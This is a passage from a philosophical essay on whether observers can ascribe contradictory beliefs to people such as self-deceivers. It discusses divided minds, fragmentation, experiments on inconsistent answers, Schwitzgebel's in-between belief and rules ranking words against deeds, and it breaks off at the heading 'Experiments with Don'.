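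O'Brien rejects the demand for a consistent background. He imagines a city state called Gullible, whose people regard trust as the highest virtue, expel anyone who doubts another's word, and believe whatever anyone tells them. This did little harm until tourists began telling them falsehoods for fun. The Gulliblians now believe that the earth is round, because of their own investigations, and also that it is flat, because the tourists told them so. Such contradictory beliefs have become common. The Gulliblians say they expect no rain but take their raincoats, and they argue that meat is murder before enjoying steak tartare with the tourists.

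An interpreter would make little progress in Gullible by treating every sign of one belief as a sign that the person lacked the opposite belief. O'Brien thinks we can still understand the people there, because we know their moral code and can imagine living by it. If so, an interpreter does not have to start by assuming that people's beliefs are consistent.

The example seems to show only that contradictions might be far more common than Davidson allowed. It is hard to see how they could be everywhere. A Gulliblian's steak dinner is evidence that he thinks eating meat is acceptable only if he also believes that steak is meat and that he is eating it. If tourists had given him contradictory beliefs about those things too, we could learn nothing from his dinner about his opinion of meat. O'Brien himself stresses how much the Gulliblians have in common with us, including beliefs that respond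 to what they see and guide what they do. Either way, the requirement of broad consistency is no reason to deny that Androvna has both beliefs, since they would be a single contradiction among otherwise consistent beliefs.

The Gulliblian moral code also doesn't answer the charge that a contradictory pair of beliefs explains nothing. The code explains how the Gulliblians acquired both beliefs about rain, but not why they take their raincoats. O'Brien answers that a Gulliblian acts on whichever belief is salient, meaning the one he is aware of at that moment. When the two alternate, he may do nothing, like the citizens who believe both that it is Christmas and that it isn't, and who stand about wondering whether to put up the holly. The idea is promising, but an interpreter who has to look for the raincoat to tell which belief is salient is no better off than Androvna's friend.

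### Dividing the mind

Davidson explained how a person can have contradictory beliefs by supposing that the mind has parts. Johnston retells Davidson's example of Carlos, who is about to retake a driving test he has failed twice. His instructor is discouraging, and Carlos reasonably believes that he will fail again. The thought is painful, especially while he is practising, and the pain causes him to believe that he will pass. The pain is not evidence that he will pass, so it is a non-intentional cause of his belief. A boundary between parts of his mind then keeps the two beliefs separate.

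The two parts of Carlos's mind are not two people. Both beliefs are about the same test, so each must belong to much the same large network of beliefs about cars, examiners and licences. An observer posits the boundary between the parts to make sense of Carlos. Davidson did not expect Carlos to find it by introspection, and it would disappear if Carlos became aware of both beliefs together.

The philosopher David Pears went further and posited a part of the mind that is organised like a person and wants the rest to form the irrational belief. Porcher repeats Tamar Gendler's objection to this. If one part of a person knows an unwelcome truth and is unhappy about it, why would it help that part to persuade another part of the opposite? Davidson's version avoids this question because it doesn't involve one part of Carlos trying to deceive another.

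John Heil objected to Davidson that a divided mind is implausible once we spell out the metaphor, and that other models can explain irrationality without one. Amen defends Davidson against Heil in *Davidson on Irrationality and Division*. Heil's second objection matters more for ascription, because if one belief and some other cause would produce the same behaviour, the behaviour is not good evidence of two beliefs.

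Division also doesn't answer the charge of emptiness. It explains how Carlos can have both beliefs without noticing, but we can't tell from it whether he will book more lessons or plan a drive to the coast.

### Beliefs with their own conditions

Other philosophers have tried to fill this gap with a view called fragmentation, which holds that a person has several bodies of belief, each consistent within itself, and relies on different ones under different conditions. David Lewis gave the classic example in 1982. Johnston describes a fuller version by Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo, in which a Londoner called Andy has conflicting ideas about Charing Cross Road. When he is walking, he relies on a mental map on which the road runs east to west, but on the train a misleading turn in the route makes him think it runs north to south. He seldom reflects on the layout of the city, so he has never noticed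 the conflict.

Ascribing both beliefs to Andy lets us predict what he will do. If he wants to reach the road on foot, he will look for a street running north to south, expecting it to cross the road. If a passenger on the train asks him which way the road runs, he will answer "north to south". Egan notes more generally that we can hardly understand how a single action could express two contradictory beliefs, but we easily understand someone who acts on one belief on some occasions and on its opposite on others. Seth Yalcin compares such a mind to an atlas in which two maps may disagree.

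Beliefs can depend on conditions even where there is no contradiction. In another example from Elga and Rayo, Jack can tell you that Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 2H if you ask him who she is, but he has no idea if you ask him who lives in 2H. Answering "Does Jack believe that Beatrice Ogden lives in 2H?" with a plain yes or no would leave out something important about him. Elga and Rayo therefore ascribe beliefs relative to "elicitation conditions", the circumstances in which a person can call on a piece of information.

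The charge of emptiness took the following form, where D is a desire and A is an action that makes sense, given D, only if p is true:

- Bp and D predict A.
- B¬p and D predict not-A.
- So Bp, B¬p and D together predict neither.

Fragmentation adds a condition to each belief:

- In condition K, Bp and D predict A.
- In condition L, B¬p and D predict not-A.

We can now use the pair to predict what the person will do, provided we can tell whether he is in K or L without first checking whether he does A. Otherwise, K means only "whenever he acts as if p", and the account still predicts nothing.

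Aaron Norby argued in 2014 that fragmentation fails this test. As Johnston describes the argument, the theory is only that active beliefs influence behaviour and inactive ones do not, with no account of what makes a belief active. Psychologists have ways of predicting which information people will draw on, but these rely on differences in subject matter, and contradictory beliefs, such as Andy's two beliefs about the direction of one road, have the same subject matter.

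Norby's criticism seems right about the theory in general, but not about Andy. Anyone can see whether Andy is on a train without knowing what he thinks about Charing Cross Road. Jack's condition, the question he has just heard, can also be identified without knowing what he believes. So whether a contradictory pair of beliefs explains anything depends on the case, and anyone who ascribes the pair has to supply the conditions each time.

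Independent conditions are still not enough to show that the states are beliefs. A man might always turn left out of his house on weekdays and right at weekends. The day of the week is an independent condition, but habit would be enough to explain this. "Belief" is the right word for Andy because the same idea combines with different desires. On the train it affects the directions he gives, what he expects to see from the window and the map he would draw for a visitor, whereas a habit of turning left produces only left turns.

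It is harder to decide whether to ascribe both beliefs in an example of O'Brien's. A physics student spends the day calculating that a motorcycle of a certain mass can't take a certain corner at a certain speed. Then he rides home and takes such a corner at that speed. His conditions, the desk and the road, are clear enough. But his riding may come from practice rather than a belief that he will make the corner. O'Brien also grants that philosophers contest all such examples. It would help to know whether the student would also bet on making the corner or advise a friend to take it at that speed.

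It is hard to say whether Androvna passes. To go beyond the desk and the mirror, one might propose that she acts on the belief that she is well whenever she has to look at or talk about her body, and on the belief that she is dying when she is arranging things for other people. This could turn out to be false, since it predicts that she would choose someone to take over her patients but brush off a colleague who asked why. If she did both, her friend would have learned something new by ascribing both beliefs. But Rorty doesn't say what Androvna would do, and the proposal only sorts the behaviour we already know about.

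The obvious proposal for Don is that his belief that Katherine is an impostor guides what he says, and his belief that she is his wife guides everything else. We can tell whether he is speaking, but this proposal repeats the observation that created the conflict. It also suggests that the impostor belief produces little besides statements that she is an impostor, which makes it look more like the weekday left turn than like Andy's map. A better test would be an action that is also a statement, such as filling in a hospital form that asks for his wife's name.

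Johnston criticises fragmentation because she thinks people sometimes use two contradictory beliefs in one episode of reasoning, and are right to do so. Her example is a smoker who has resolved for the fourth time to give up. The smoker's record is good evidence that she will smoke again. But if that is all she believes, there seems little point in the resolution, and it would be wrong to promise anyone that she will stop. If she believes only that she will succeed, she ignores her record. Johnston concludes that the smoker should believe both and use them together, because any decision based on only one would neglect something important.

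If Johnston is right, the charge of emptiness applies again, because we no longer have a condition for predicting which belief will guide the smoker. But it isn't clear that the example requires two beliefs. A smoker who intends to stop and thinks she may well fail also has good reason to give her cigarettes away. Johnston doubts that the smoker could work out what to do from degrees of belief, but she seems able to work out quite a lot from an intention together with a realistic estimate of the risk.

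### Voices, cold water and paralysed arms

Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim tried to show contradictory beliefs in the laboratory in the late 1970s. They defined self-deception as having two contradictory beliefs at the same time and being unaware of one of them because of some motive. *Real self-deception* (Mele 1997) describes their test. People listened to recorded voices and said whether each was their own, while the experimenters measured bodily reactions such as the galvanic skin response, a change in how well the skin conducts electricity that accompanies arousal. Some people said that their own voice was not theirs, yet their skin reacted as it usually does when people recognise their own voice.

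Gur and Sackeim took the spoken answer as evidence of one belief and the bodily reaction as evidence of the opposite belief. Their design has an advantage over stories like Androvna's because they measured the reaction while the person was answering, which makes a change of mind between the two pieces of evidence unlikely.

Mele objects that a skin response need not show a belief. The body may react to one's own voice at a lower threshold than even unconscious recognition requires. He also cites Douglas and Gibbins, who found similar reactions to the voices of acquaintances. So the reaction might show at most that the voice seemed familiar to the listener. Believing that a voice is familiar does not contradict believing that it is not one's own.

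This objection seems decisive against the experiment as evidence of two beliefs. The listeners may still have had the second belief, but ascribing it to them requires more than a skin reaction. The reaction is a single effect, and nothing in the experiment shows it combining with the listeners' desires as Andy's map combines with his. The evidence would be stronger if listeners who had denied hearing themselves could still win money by picking out their own voice.

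Mele also discusses a 1984 experiment by George Quattrone and Amos Tversky. People held a forearm in cold water for as long as they could bear it. The experimenters then told some of them that a healthy heart goes with greater tolerance of the cold, and others that it goes with less. On a second trial, people tended to shift their tolerance in the direction they had been told went with a healthy heart. Most denied having tried to. Quattrone and Tversky inferred that many of them believed they hadn't tried but also unconsciously believed they had.

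Mele accepts that many of these people did try and that most of their denials were sincere, but he sees no need for the second belief. They wanted a healthy heart and believed that a change in tolerance would be a sign of one. That desire and that belief are enough to produce the change, so a further belief that they were trying to produce it would explain nothing more. Anyone who insists on it has to assume that people always know at some level what is motivating them, and Quattrone and Tversky give no argument for that.

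Anosognosia provides a candidate from neurology. People with this condition are unaware of a disability that brain damage has caused, and in the cases at issue they deny that an arm or a leg is paralysed. Neil Levy argued in 2009 that some of them believe that the limb is healthy and also believe, or strongly suspect, that it is not. Porcher examines the evidence:

- Cold water in the ear can make the condition disappear for a while, and patients then seem to recognise that they had known about the paralysis all along. Porcher replies that this may be hindsight.
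- A patient who could not consciously see the left side of a drawing said that two houses looked identical, although one was on fire on that side. When asked where she would rather live, she reliably chose the house that wasn't burning. But she had a different condition, called neglect, and being able to use information in a forced choice is a long way from believing it.
- Some patients exaggerate, as one did who said that his paralysed arm was the stronger one. Levy hears a denial that is too emphatic, but the patient may simply be making things up without knowing it.
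- With gentle pressing, some patients admit that the arm is weak or paralysed. They may be learning this from the conversation.

The neurologist V. S. Ramachandran also tested such patients' behaviour by offering three of them, over 19 trials in all, a choice between a one-handed task with a small prize and a two-handed task with a larger one. They nearly always chose the two-handed task. Their choices therefore agree with what they say, and the evidence for the opposite belief is more indirect. This makes anosognosia a weaker case for two beliefs than Don's, in which years of shared life conflict with what he says.

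### Inconsistent answers about whales

People without brain damage might have inconsistent beliefs about ordinary things. Sommer and Lombrozo wrote in *Do Whales Have Hair?* (2025) that psychologists had little direct evidence of this. A 2012 study found that people who gave more credence to the theory that Princess Diana was murdered also gave more to the theory that she faked her own death, but later work traced that correlation almost entirely to people who rejected both theories. Other studies asked people the same question twice and got different answers, but the questions were about things like the share of the world's airports that are in the United States, so the answers were probably guesses.

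Sommer and Lombrozo set three criteria for ascribing both beliefs. A person must give inconsistent answers without a chance to learn anything new in between, the answers must plausibly express beliefs rather than guesses, and the person must acknowledge the inconsistency.

Their first study had 500 participants, all adults in the United States. Each of them answered one of four sets of three questions, such as:

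1. Do whales have hair?
2. Are whales mammals?
3. Do all mammals have hair?

Half of the design used this order, which the experimenters called opaque because participants were asked about whales and hair before anything reminded them of what they knew about mammals. In the transparent order, the questions ran from 3 to 1. Participants could always answer "I don't know", and anyone who did so counted as consistent.

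In the opaque order, 20.5% of participants gave inconsistent answers, compared with 8% in the transparent order. Everyone then saw all three questions again beside their own answers and could ask to change an answer. People with inconsistent answers were much more likely to ask. Of the 83 participants who chose to revise, about 70% chose to change an answer responsible for an inconsistency.

Sommer and Lombrozo ran a second study to test whether people had only changed how they understood a question. The 274 participants answered one set of questions of the original kind and one set designed to mislead. A misleading set asked whether all ducks lay eggs, whether male ducks lay eggs, and whether male ducks are ducks. Someone who answers "yes, no, yes" has probably taken the first question to be about species of duck, and has no inconsistent beliefs.

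On the original kind of set, 21.9% of participants gave inconsistent answers, close to the result of the first study. On the misleading sets, 37.7% did. The experimenters asked those with inconsistent answers what had gone wrong. On the misleading sets, 87% blamed their interpretation of the question and 8% blamed their answers. On the original sets, 56% blamed their interpretation and 42% their answers.

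Sommer and Lombrozo's three criteria are that a person answered inconsistently, wanted to revise, and blamed the answers rather than the question. In the second study, 8% of participants, or about 22 people, met all three. Sommer and Lombrozo consider this a very conservative estimate. Its interpretation of the responses is strict, because it excludes everyone who blamed the question, and some of them may have been excusing a mistake.

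How good is this as evidence of contradictory beliefs? Take a participant who says that whales have no hair, that whales are mammals and that all mammals have hair. Write h for "whales have hair" and m for "whales are mammals". The answers express these beliefs:

- B¬h
- Bm
- B(if m, then h)

The three propositions cannot all be true, but none is the negation of another. To ascribe Bh as well as B¬h, we would have to assume that the participant has inferred from his other two beliefs that whales have hair. The obvious explanation of his answers is that he hasn't. His inconsistency is like that of the tenant with the two clauses in her lease, except that it takes three steps rather than two. The experiment shows that people can have inconsistent sets of beliefs, which few philosophers deny, but it doesn't show whether anyone believes both p and not-p.

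Participants may also have held the two beliefs at different times. A participant who has never thought about whales' skin might form the belief that they are hairless when he reads the opening question and lose it two questions later, when he remembers that all mammals have hair. He has received no new information, but he could have drawn an inference. Sommer and Lombrozo reply that the exchange was very brief and that his dispositions to give the inconsistent answers were present together. That is plausible for most of the 22, though the experiment can't rule out a quick change of mind.

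Finally, all of the evidence is verbal. Nobody had to do anything that depended on whether whales have hair. The studies therefore show how rule A works when we apply it to several answers, but not how it works when what people say conflicts with what they do.

### Access or compartments

Sommer and Lombrozo also use their results to argue that people can hold inconsistent beliefs without keeping them in separate mental compartments. In their view, people correct an inconsistency only among beliefs that are accessible in memory at the same time. They build on a 2023 paper by Sommer and colleagues, which argued that we should expect inconsistency and that consistency needs explaining. Nobody could check all their beliefs against one another. If someone's beliefs were built from only 100 independent propositions, a complete truth table would have 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 10³⁰.

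This explains the effect of question order. Someone who has just said that all mammals have hair and that whales are mammals has both facts in mind when asked whether whales have hair, while someone asked without those earlier questions may think only of smooth grey skin. This explanation avoids the problem with fragmentation, because the experimenters chose the order before anyone answered and the condition is therefore independent of the behaviour.

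Fragmentation has more difficulty explaining the whale case. If each fragment covers a topic, all three beliefs about whales and mammals should be in one fragment, where they should be consistent. A defender could shrink the fragments until each contained a single belief, but then they would no longer group beliefs and would explain nothing. Sommer and Lombrozo add that most theories of fragmentation are too undeveloped to make definite predictions about their questions.

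Their argument counts against dividing beliefs by topic. It has much less force against Elga and Rayo, who divide beliefs by the conditions in which a person can access them and would treat the two question orders as two such conditions. The remaining disagreement is about whether a mind has lasting divisions or only occasionally fails to bring the right facts together. Repeated testing could help settle it. If the divisions last, Andy should switch back to his other map every time he boards the train, until someone points out the conflict. A passing failure of memory gives no reason to expect such a regular pattern. Sommer and Lombrozo questioned each participant on a single occasion, so their results can't show whether anyone switches back and forth.

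Neither explanation fits Don well. Participants who saw their inconsistent answers side by side usually wanted to change one, and Lewis thought that a person who noticed a conflict between fragments would correct it. Don faces the conflict every day without correcting it, so if he has both beliefs, poor access is unlikely to be keeping them apart.

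## Ascribing neither belief

If ascribing both beliefs to Don or Androvna explains too little, an observer can decline to ascribe either. People do this for different reasons, some of which leave open what the subject believes.

A new neighbour might see Don come home arm in arm with Katherine one evening and hear him call her an impostor the next. The neighbour would have too little evidence to say what Don believes. Watching him for a few months might settle the question, but if Don moved away first, the neighbour would never find out. Every theory of belief allows that observers are sometimes ignorant in this way, so someone who replies "we can't tell" has not yet given a theory's answer about what Don believes.

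"He believes neither" would be an answer (¬Bp and ¬B¬p). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sophie Archer defended such a view of self-deception in 2013, arguing that attitudes such as hope, suspicion and anxiety explain the typical cases without any belief about the matter. Androvna might hope that she is well and suspect that she is dying without believing either. That could still be true of her even if we knew everything about her. But if Porcher is right that a mere suspicion can't account for the will and the letters, dropping the belief that she is well doesn't help.

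There may also be no fact about whether Androvna believes that she is dying or believes that she is well. Each ascription might be neither quite right nor quite wrong. This view differs from Archer's, which denies that she has either belief. Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, stresses that we could know everything about a person and still be unable to classify her as believing or not believing, so the difficulty is not due to ignorance.

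### Belief as a cluster of dispositions

Schwitzgebel thinks so because of his account of belief. The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle suggested in 1949 that a belief is a group of dispositions. A disposition is a tendency to do something under certain conditions, as salt tends to dissolve in water. Someone who believes that the ice is thin will say so, but will also skate warily, shudder, picture disasters and warn other skaters.

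Schwitzgebel calls the group of dispositions that people associate with a belief its dispositional stereotype. In his example, Joe believes that there is beer in his fridge. The stereotype for this belief includes dispositions of three kinds:

- behavioural, such as going to the fridge when he wants a beer;
- phenomenal, meaning dispositions to have certain conscious experiences, such as feeling surprised if the beer has gone;
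- cognitive, such as concluding that there is beer in the house.

On this account, believing something just means matching the stereotype for that belief closely enough and in the respects that matter. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. Even being ready to say "p" to oneself isn't sufficient for believing it, because people sometimes assent to sentences they don't properly understand.

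Because the account includes phenomenal and cognitive dispositions, it avoids an old objection to defining belief by behaviour. The philosopher Galen Strawson imagined creatures that have beliefs about the weather but cannot act on them. Schwitzgebel can agree that they have beliefs, since they still expect rain and draw conclusions from the clouds.

People often fail to do what their beliefs would lead us to expect, and usually this doesn't count against their having those beliefs. Joe may believe there is beer in his fridge but be too stingy to offer his guest one. His stinginess excuses the failure because it explains his silence without casting doubt on the belief, and once the guest leaves he will go to the fridge as usual. Schwitzgebel thinks no firm rule separates excused failures from unexcused ones. But excuses must have limits, or an observer could defend any ascription by excusing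 every failure to fit it.

*Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* uses these ideas in an argument for in-between states, which runs roughly as follows:

1. To believe that p is to have enough of the dispositions in the stereotype for p.
2. Some people have part of the cluster and lack the rest, without an excuse.
3. Between having all the dispositions and having none there is a range of cases, with no sharp line where believing begins.
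4. So with some people it is not quite right either to ascribe the belief or to deny it.

Anyone who takes beliefs to be stored representations will reject line 1. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* offers them a parallel argument. Most of them agree that a representation must play a certain role to count as a belief, in which case some representations will play only part of that role. This argument works against everyone except those who think a representation only has to be stored to be a belief.

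### Juliet

Schwitzgebel's main example is Juliet, a white American philosophy professor. She has studied the evidence that people of all races are equally intelligent, finds it compelling, and defends this view sincerely and vehemently. Yet on the first day of term the black students never look bright to her. An insightful comment surprises her more when a black student makes it, and her bias affects her marking. When she helps to choose a new office manager, she needs more evidence of an applicant's ability if the applicant is black. She may know all this about herself and be trying to change.

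Juliet's dispositions conflict within each of the three kinds, though her case is often described as a conflict between words and deeds. She argues for p but marks unfairly. She is shocked by racist remarks, but also by clever remarks from black students. She accepts the general conclusion that the races are equal, but draws conclusions about particular people that do not fit it.

Nothing seems to excuse this. Schwitzgebel contrasts such cases with a man who trembles on a glass floor high in the air. He would not deny that the man believes the floor will hold, because the trembling departs from the stereotype in only one narrow and arguably excusable way. So we can use his account to decide what the visitor to the Grand Canyon believes, which we could not do with the weakened rules A′ and N′.

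What we should say about Juliet depends on why someone is asking. If we want to know which side she will take in a debate, "she believes that the races are equal" will do. If one black student is advising another about whether to take her class, "she doesn't think black people are as smart as white people" is fair. Someone who wants to describe her carefully and in general should say neither and set out her dispositions instead. Schwitzgebel compares her to a computer that is stable except after a print job. Its owner can call it stable when lending it for games and unstable when lending it to print a dissertation, but would describe it best by saying when it crashes.

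A degree of belief, such as 0.6 confidence that the races are equal, would not describe Juliet well. When she thinks about the question she is certain that they are equal, but in the classroom she reacts like someone confident of the opposite. The philosopher Darrell Rowbottom has suggested that in cases like this the degree of belief changes with the context. Schwitzgebel objects that this leaves no answer to what Juliet believes while she is mowing the lawn and thinking about something else. She can also react in both ways at once, as when she marks a black student's essay on racial equality and agrees with its conclusion but undervalues the essay.

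On this account, Juliet can't have both beliefs either. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, compares having both to having the full profiles of an extravert and an introvert at the same time. If he is right, rule C holds for all clear cases of belief, and for a better reason than everyday usage. But the reason depends on his account of belief, and he admits that using it against people who ascribe both beliefs comes close to begging the question.

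He has another argument that doesn't depend on it. To make sense of the claim that someone believes both p and not-p, we have to add in which respects the person acts like a believer of each. Once we have done so, he thinks, "believes both" adds nothing. This seems right about Juliet, but less so about Andy and his two ideas of Charing Cross Road. Schwitzgebel counts that kind of case as in between too. But we can use the two maps to predict what Andy will do in situations where nobody has observed him, and we would need them to list his dispositions. Schwitzgebel can reply that the maps are representations, and that having a representation is not the same as believing what it represents. The dispute about Andy is then largely about what to call a belief.

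### Self-deception and real indeterminacy

Geraldine, another of Schwitzgebel's examples, is closer to Androvna. Her teenage son Adam smokes marijuana. Over lunch she criticises a friend whose daughter uses drugs, and sincerely denies that Adam has any such problem. When he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, she is afraid and sees through his excuses. In some moods she would tell her therapist that he smokes, and in others she would sincerely take it back. Schwitzgebel holds that when she is busy with a client's account at work, there is no further question of what she believes "underneath it all".

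Porcher recommends treating all self-deceivers like this. After describing Androvna's tendencies in detail, the observer should compare them with the stereotypes of various beliefs and investigate how she came to have this mixture. He conceded in 2012 that nobody had yet worked out such an account of self-deception, but he thought existing theories already contained much of the material for one.

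Porcher draws support from Eric Funkhouser, who argued in 2009 that we cannot say precisely what self-deceivers believe because there is "a real indeterminacy", not because our view of them is limited. Porcher interprets this as an indeterminacy in the everyday concepts of belief and desire. Androvna's tendencies could be definite, just as a balding man has a definite number of hairs, even if "believes that she is dying" neither fits her nor fails to fit. Funkhouser also wrote that self-deceivers produce a "confused belief-like condition", which suggests that he attributes the indeterminacy to something unusual about their minds as well as to our words. On either interpretation, watching Androvna for longer would not settle whether she believes that she is dying.

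To show that the indeterminacy is real and not just lasting ignorance, Porcher relies on a premise from Jeffrey Foss. Nobody can observe beliefs in the head independently, Foss holds, so the only test of an ascription is how well it explains. On this view, if no ascription explains Androvna's behaviour well, there is no further fact about her belief for us to be ignorant of. A realist about stored representations will reject the premise and say that Androvna may have a stored belief that she is dying, however badly it explains what she does. So Funkhouser's claim is convincing only to someone who already takes belief to be a pattern in what people do, think and feel.

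Others doubt that our everyday concepts fail here. Bortolotti and Mameli, in *Self-Deception, Delusion and the Boundaries of Folk Psychology*, argue that self-deception and motivated delusions are beliefs driven by personal interests, a familiar enough idea. Rose and colleagues' experiments also suggest that ordinary people ascribe a belief to someone like Don without much difficulty.

Don is a harder case for Schwitzgebel's account than Juliet, because it is less clear whether he has an excuse. If disturbed emotions or a fear of hospital keep him at home, as Coltheart and colleagues' explanation suggests, his conduct is excused and he simply believes that Katherine is an impostor. If not, he is in between believing it and not believing it. Schwitzgebel says there is no rule for judging excuses.

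### "In between" as a verdict

The verdict "in between" meets the weakest form of the completeness requirement, but so does the empty rule that every leftover case is indeterminate. Schwitzgebel's account improves on that rule by specifying that a case is indeterminate when the subject has part of the cluster and lacks the rest without an excuse. The account can therefore distinguish indeterminacy from lack of evidence, which the empty rule cannot do. For example, a stranger in a photograph may have every disposition in the cluster, even though we have seen none of them manifested.

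Schwitzgebel rejects the demand for a yes or no answer to whether someone believes something. For those who insist that every statement is either true or false, he suggests counting "Juliet believes that p" as true only if she clearly does. It is then false that she believes p and false that she believes not-p, but true that she "in-between believes" each. He points out that this doesn't remove the vagueness, since some people will be on the border between believing and in-between believing.

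Other vague words raise the same difficulty. Keefe (2026), in *Belief, Certainty and Vagueness*, argues that belief is vague in several dimensions at once, as "heap" depends on both the number of grains and their arrangement. She counts conflict cases among the possible borderline cases and leaves the logic to general theories of vagueness. She has defended one of these, supervaluationism, elsewhere. On that theory, a statement containing a vague word is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the word precise, and false if it is false on every one. Otherwise it is neither. Here are some ways of making "believes" precise for Juliet:

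| What decides belief | Juliet believes p | Juliet believes not-p |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere avowals | Yes | No |
| Everything else she does | No | Yes |
| Both, and they must agree | No | No |
| Either one is enough | Yes | Yes |

If all four rows are acceptable, "Juliet believes p" and "Juliet believes not-p" are each neither true nor false. But "either she believes p or she doesn't" is true in every row, which may be why people feel there must be an answer. Rule C fails only in the last row, which corresponds to the original rules A and N. A theorist who excludes that row can keep C without exception and still decline to say which belief Juliet has. Schwitzgebel's argument about extraverts and introverts would be a reason to exclude it.

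### Describing and explaining

The remaining demand was to explain all of the subject's behaviour. A full description of Androvna's dispositions would mention the will, the letters and the neglected symptoms, so it would not ignore half of the evidence, but it may not explain any of them. Porcher faulted contradictory beliefs for having no explanatory power, but "Androvna is in an in-between state" has none either. As he notes, quoting Maura Tumulty, the label is just a convenient way of reporting that someone fits none of the relevant stereotypes.

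The description can support predictions because a disposition links a condition to a result. If Juliet tends to undervalue black students' essays, she will probably undervalue the next one. Predicting what she will do in a new kind of situation requires a pattern. Schwitzgebel lists some familiar ones, such as drivers who know just how far to turn the wheel to get into their own driveways but can't put it into words. For Androvna, the proposed pattern that she avoids her own body and makes arrangements for other people is still the best available. A friend who ascribes both beliefs to her needs the same pattern, and neither friend has tested it.

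Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object more generally that dispositions are superficial. If belief is a stored representation, we can explain Joe's walk to the fridge by saying that he retrieved the representation that there is beer in it. But if believing that there is beer in the fridge just is being disposed to walk there and so on, citing the belief seems to explain the walk about as well as solubility explains why salt dissolves. Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, notes that Schwitzgebel calls his own account superficial, in the sense that it identifies belief with a surface pattern rather than with whatever causes the pattern.

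Schwitzgebel replies that a deeper account of belief is better only if we actually have one. Something inside extraverts explains why they like parties, but that is no reason to define extraversion as an internal switch set to "E". He thinks the idea that each belief has its own stored representation is about as well supported as the switch. This is a good answer to the charge that he has left something out, because psychologists can still look for the causes, but it is weaker against the idea that beliefs themselves cause behaviour. In *How in between cases of belief differ* (2015), Schwitzgebel concedes that beliefs seem to cause behaviour and that it isn't clear his account allows this.

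### The subject's irrationality

Something seems to be wrong with Juliet's thinking, and a theorist who ascribes both beliefs to her can explain it as a contradiction between them. It is harder to explain if we ascribe neither. In *Dissonance and Irrationality*, Borgoni (2014) objects that Schwitzgebel's account misses the psychological conflict behind such cases, and she ascribes two contradictory beliefs in some of them. In *Dissonance and Doxastic Resistance* (2015), she describes a kind of irrationality in which people judge one of their own beliefs to be false but cannot get rid of it. Juliet could be irrational in this way only if she has the racist belief.

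Schwitzgebel can reply, because he holds that stereotypes partly reflect how we think people ought to think, feel and behave, as well as regularities in how they do. If Geraldine reasoned things through, she would not deny at lunch what she suspects at midnight. Her dispositions are incoherent even if they don't amount to two beliefs. Similarly, Juliet accepts that race is no guide to intelligence and then treats it as one, which is a mistake in reasoning however we describe her beliefs.

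The reply succeeds, but it shows that the label "in between" conveys little. Schwitzgebel also applies it to his own slow forgetting of the surname of his college roommate's best friend, which is not irrational. Only the detailed description distinguishes his case from Juliet's, whereas "she has contradictory beliefs" identifies a fault on its own.

Borgoni also objects that the account goes wrong when people ascribe beliefs to themselves. If someone asks Juliet whether she believes that the races are equally intelligent, she will consider the evidence and say "yes", but on Schwitzgebel's account her answer is not quite correct. Archer (2018) develops a similar criticism in *Why 'believes' is not a vague predicate*. She argues that a belief not only helps to explain a person's behaviour but is also what that person takes to be true, and that we can see this in how people decide what to believe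 and how they report it. She concludes that "believes" is not vague.

Schwitzgebel accepts that people may not know what they believe. He says sincerely that family matters more to him than work, but he leaves home early, comes back late and thinks about philosophy on holiday. His wife asks whether he really believes it, and he thinks the best answer is "kind of". This example counts against Archer's view, because the question makes sense and Schwitzgebel could not answer it just by reconsidering how much families matter. It may not satisfy Borgoni, but her own view has an odd consequence. In *Dissonance and Moorean Propositions* (2015), she argues that people like Juliet are sometimes justified in asserting a Moorean proposition. The standard example, from G. E. Moore, is "It's raining, but I don't believe that it is". Juliet's might be "The races are equal, but I believe that they aren't".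 "The races are equal, but I don't fully believe it" sounds much more natural.

### Blame for what people half believe

A student whose essay Juliet has undervalued might find "in between" too lenient a description of her. It allows Juliet to say that calling her a believer in racial inequality isn't quite accurate. On the version that treats every statement as either true or false, she can even truthfully deny having the racist belief.

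*Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* presents Schwitzgebel's account as less comfortable than the view that sincere judgement is enough for belief. On that view, Juliet could settle what she believes about race just by thinking about it carefully. On Schwitzgebel's account, she can't claim the egalitarian belief until she changes how she reacts to people, which is slow and difficult. He expects praise and blame to divide as her dispositions do. We can praise her for assessing the research well, but not for deep egalitarian convictions, and we can criticise her for her assumptions about her students.

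This seems a fair division, and most of the blame doesn't depend on what we call Juliet's state of mind. She marks some students down because of their race, whether she believes they are less intelligent, half believes it or merely reacts as if she did. The label matters more when someone excuses her on the grounds that she sincerely rejects racism. Schwitzgebel answers that she doesn't fully reject it.

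## Ranking what people say against what they do

A theorist who wants a definite verdict on Don can let one kind of evidence outrank the other. Both kinds still count, but the lower-ranking kind decides only when the higher-ranking kind leaves the matter open. There are two such rules, words first (W) and deeds first (D):

- (W) If S sincerely avows that p, then S believes that p and does not believe that not-p, whatever S does. If S's avowals leave the matter open, S's non-verbal behaviour decides.
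- (D) If a belief that p is the best explanation of S's non-verbal behaviour, then S believes that p and does not believe that not-p, whatever S says. If the behaviour leaves the matter open, S's avowals decide.

W implies that Don believes Katherine is an impostor, and D implies that he believes she is his wife. Neither rule ever ascribes contradictory beliefs, so a theorist who adopts either one can keep rule C without exceptions.

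Both rankings are strict, or "lexicographic", like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. Under W, no number of dinners with Katherine can override Don's sincere statement that she is an impostor, whereas enough dinners might if we weighed the evidence instead.

The weakened rules A′ and N′ left ten cells blank in the enlarged table, the one with a "mixed" row and a "mixed" column. The rankings deal with those ten as follows:

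| S avows | S's behaviour supports | Words first | Deeds first |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | not-p | Bp | B¬p |
| not-p | p | B¬p | Bp |
| p | mixed | Bp | Bp |
| not-p | mixed | B¬p | B¬p |
| mixed | p | Bp | Bp |
| mixed | not-p | B¬p | B¬p |
| mixed | nothing either way | blank | blank |
| neither | mixed | blank | blank |
| mixed | mixed | blank | blank |
| neither | nothing either way | blank | blank |

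Each ranking fills six of the ten, and they disagree only in the first two rows. Neither helps with Pierre, whose avowals conflict with each other, or with Androvna, who deflects her friends' questions and whose behaviour is evidence for contradictory beliefs. If a friend got Androvna to say sincerely that she was well, we would ascribe that belief to her under both rankings because of one remark, despite the will and the letters.

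### Experiments with Don

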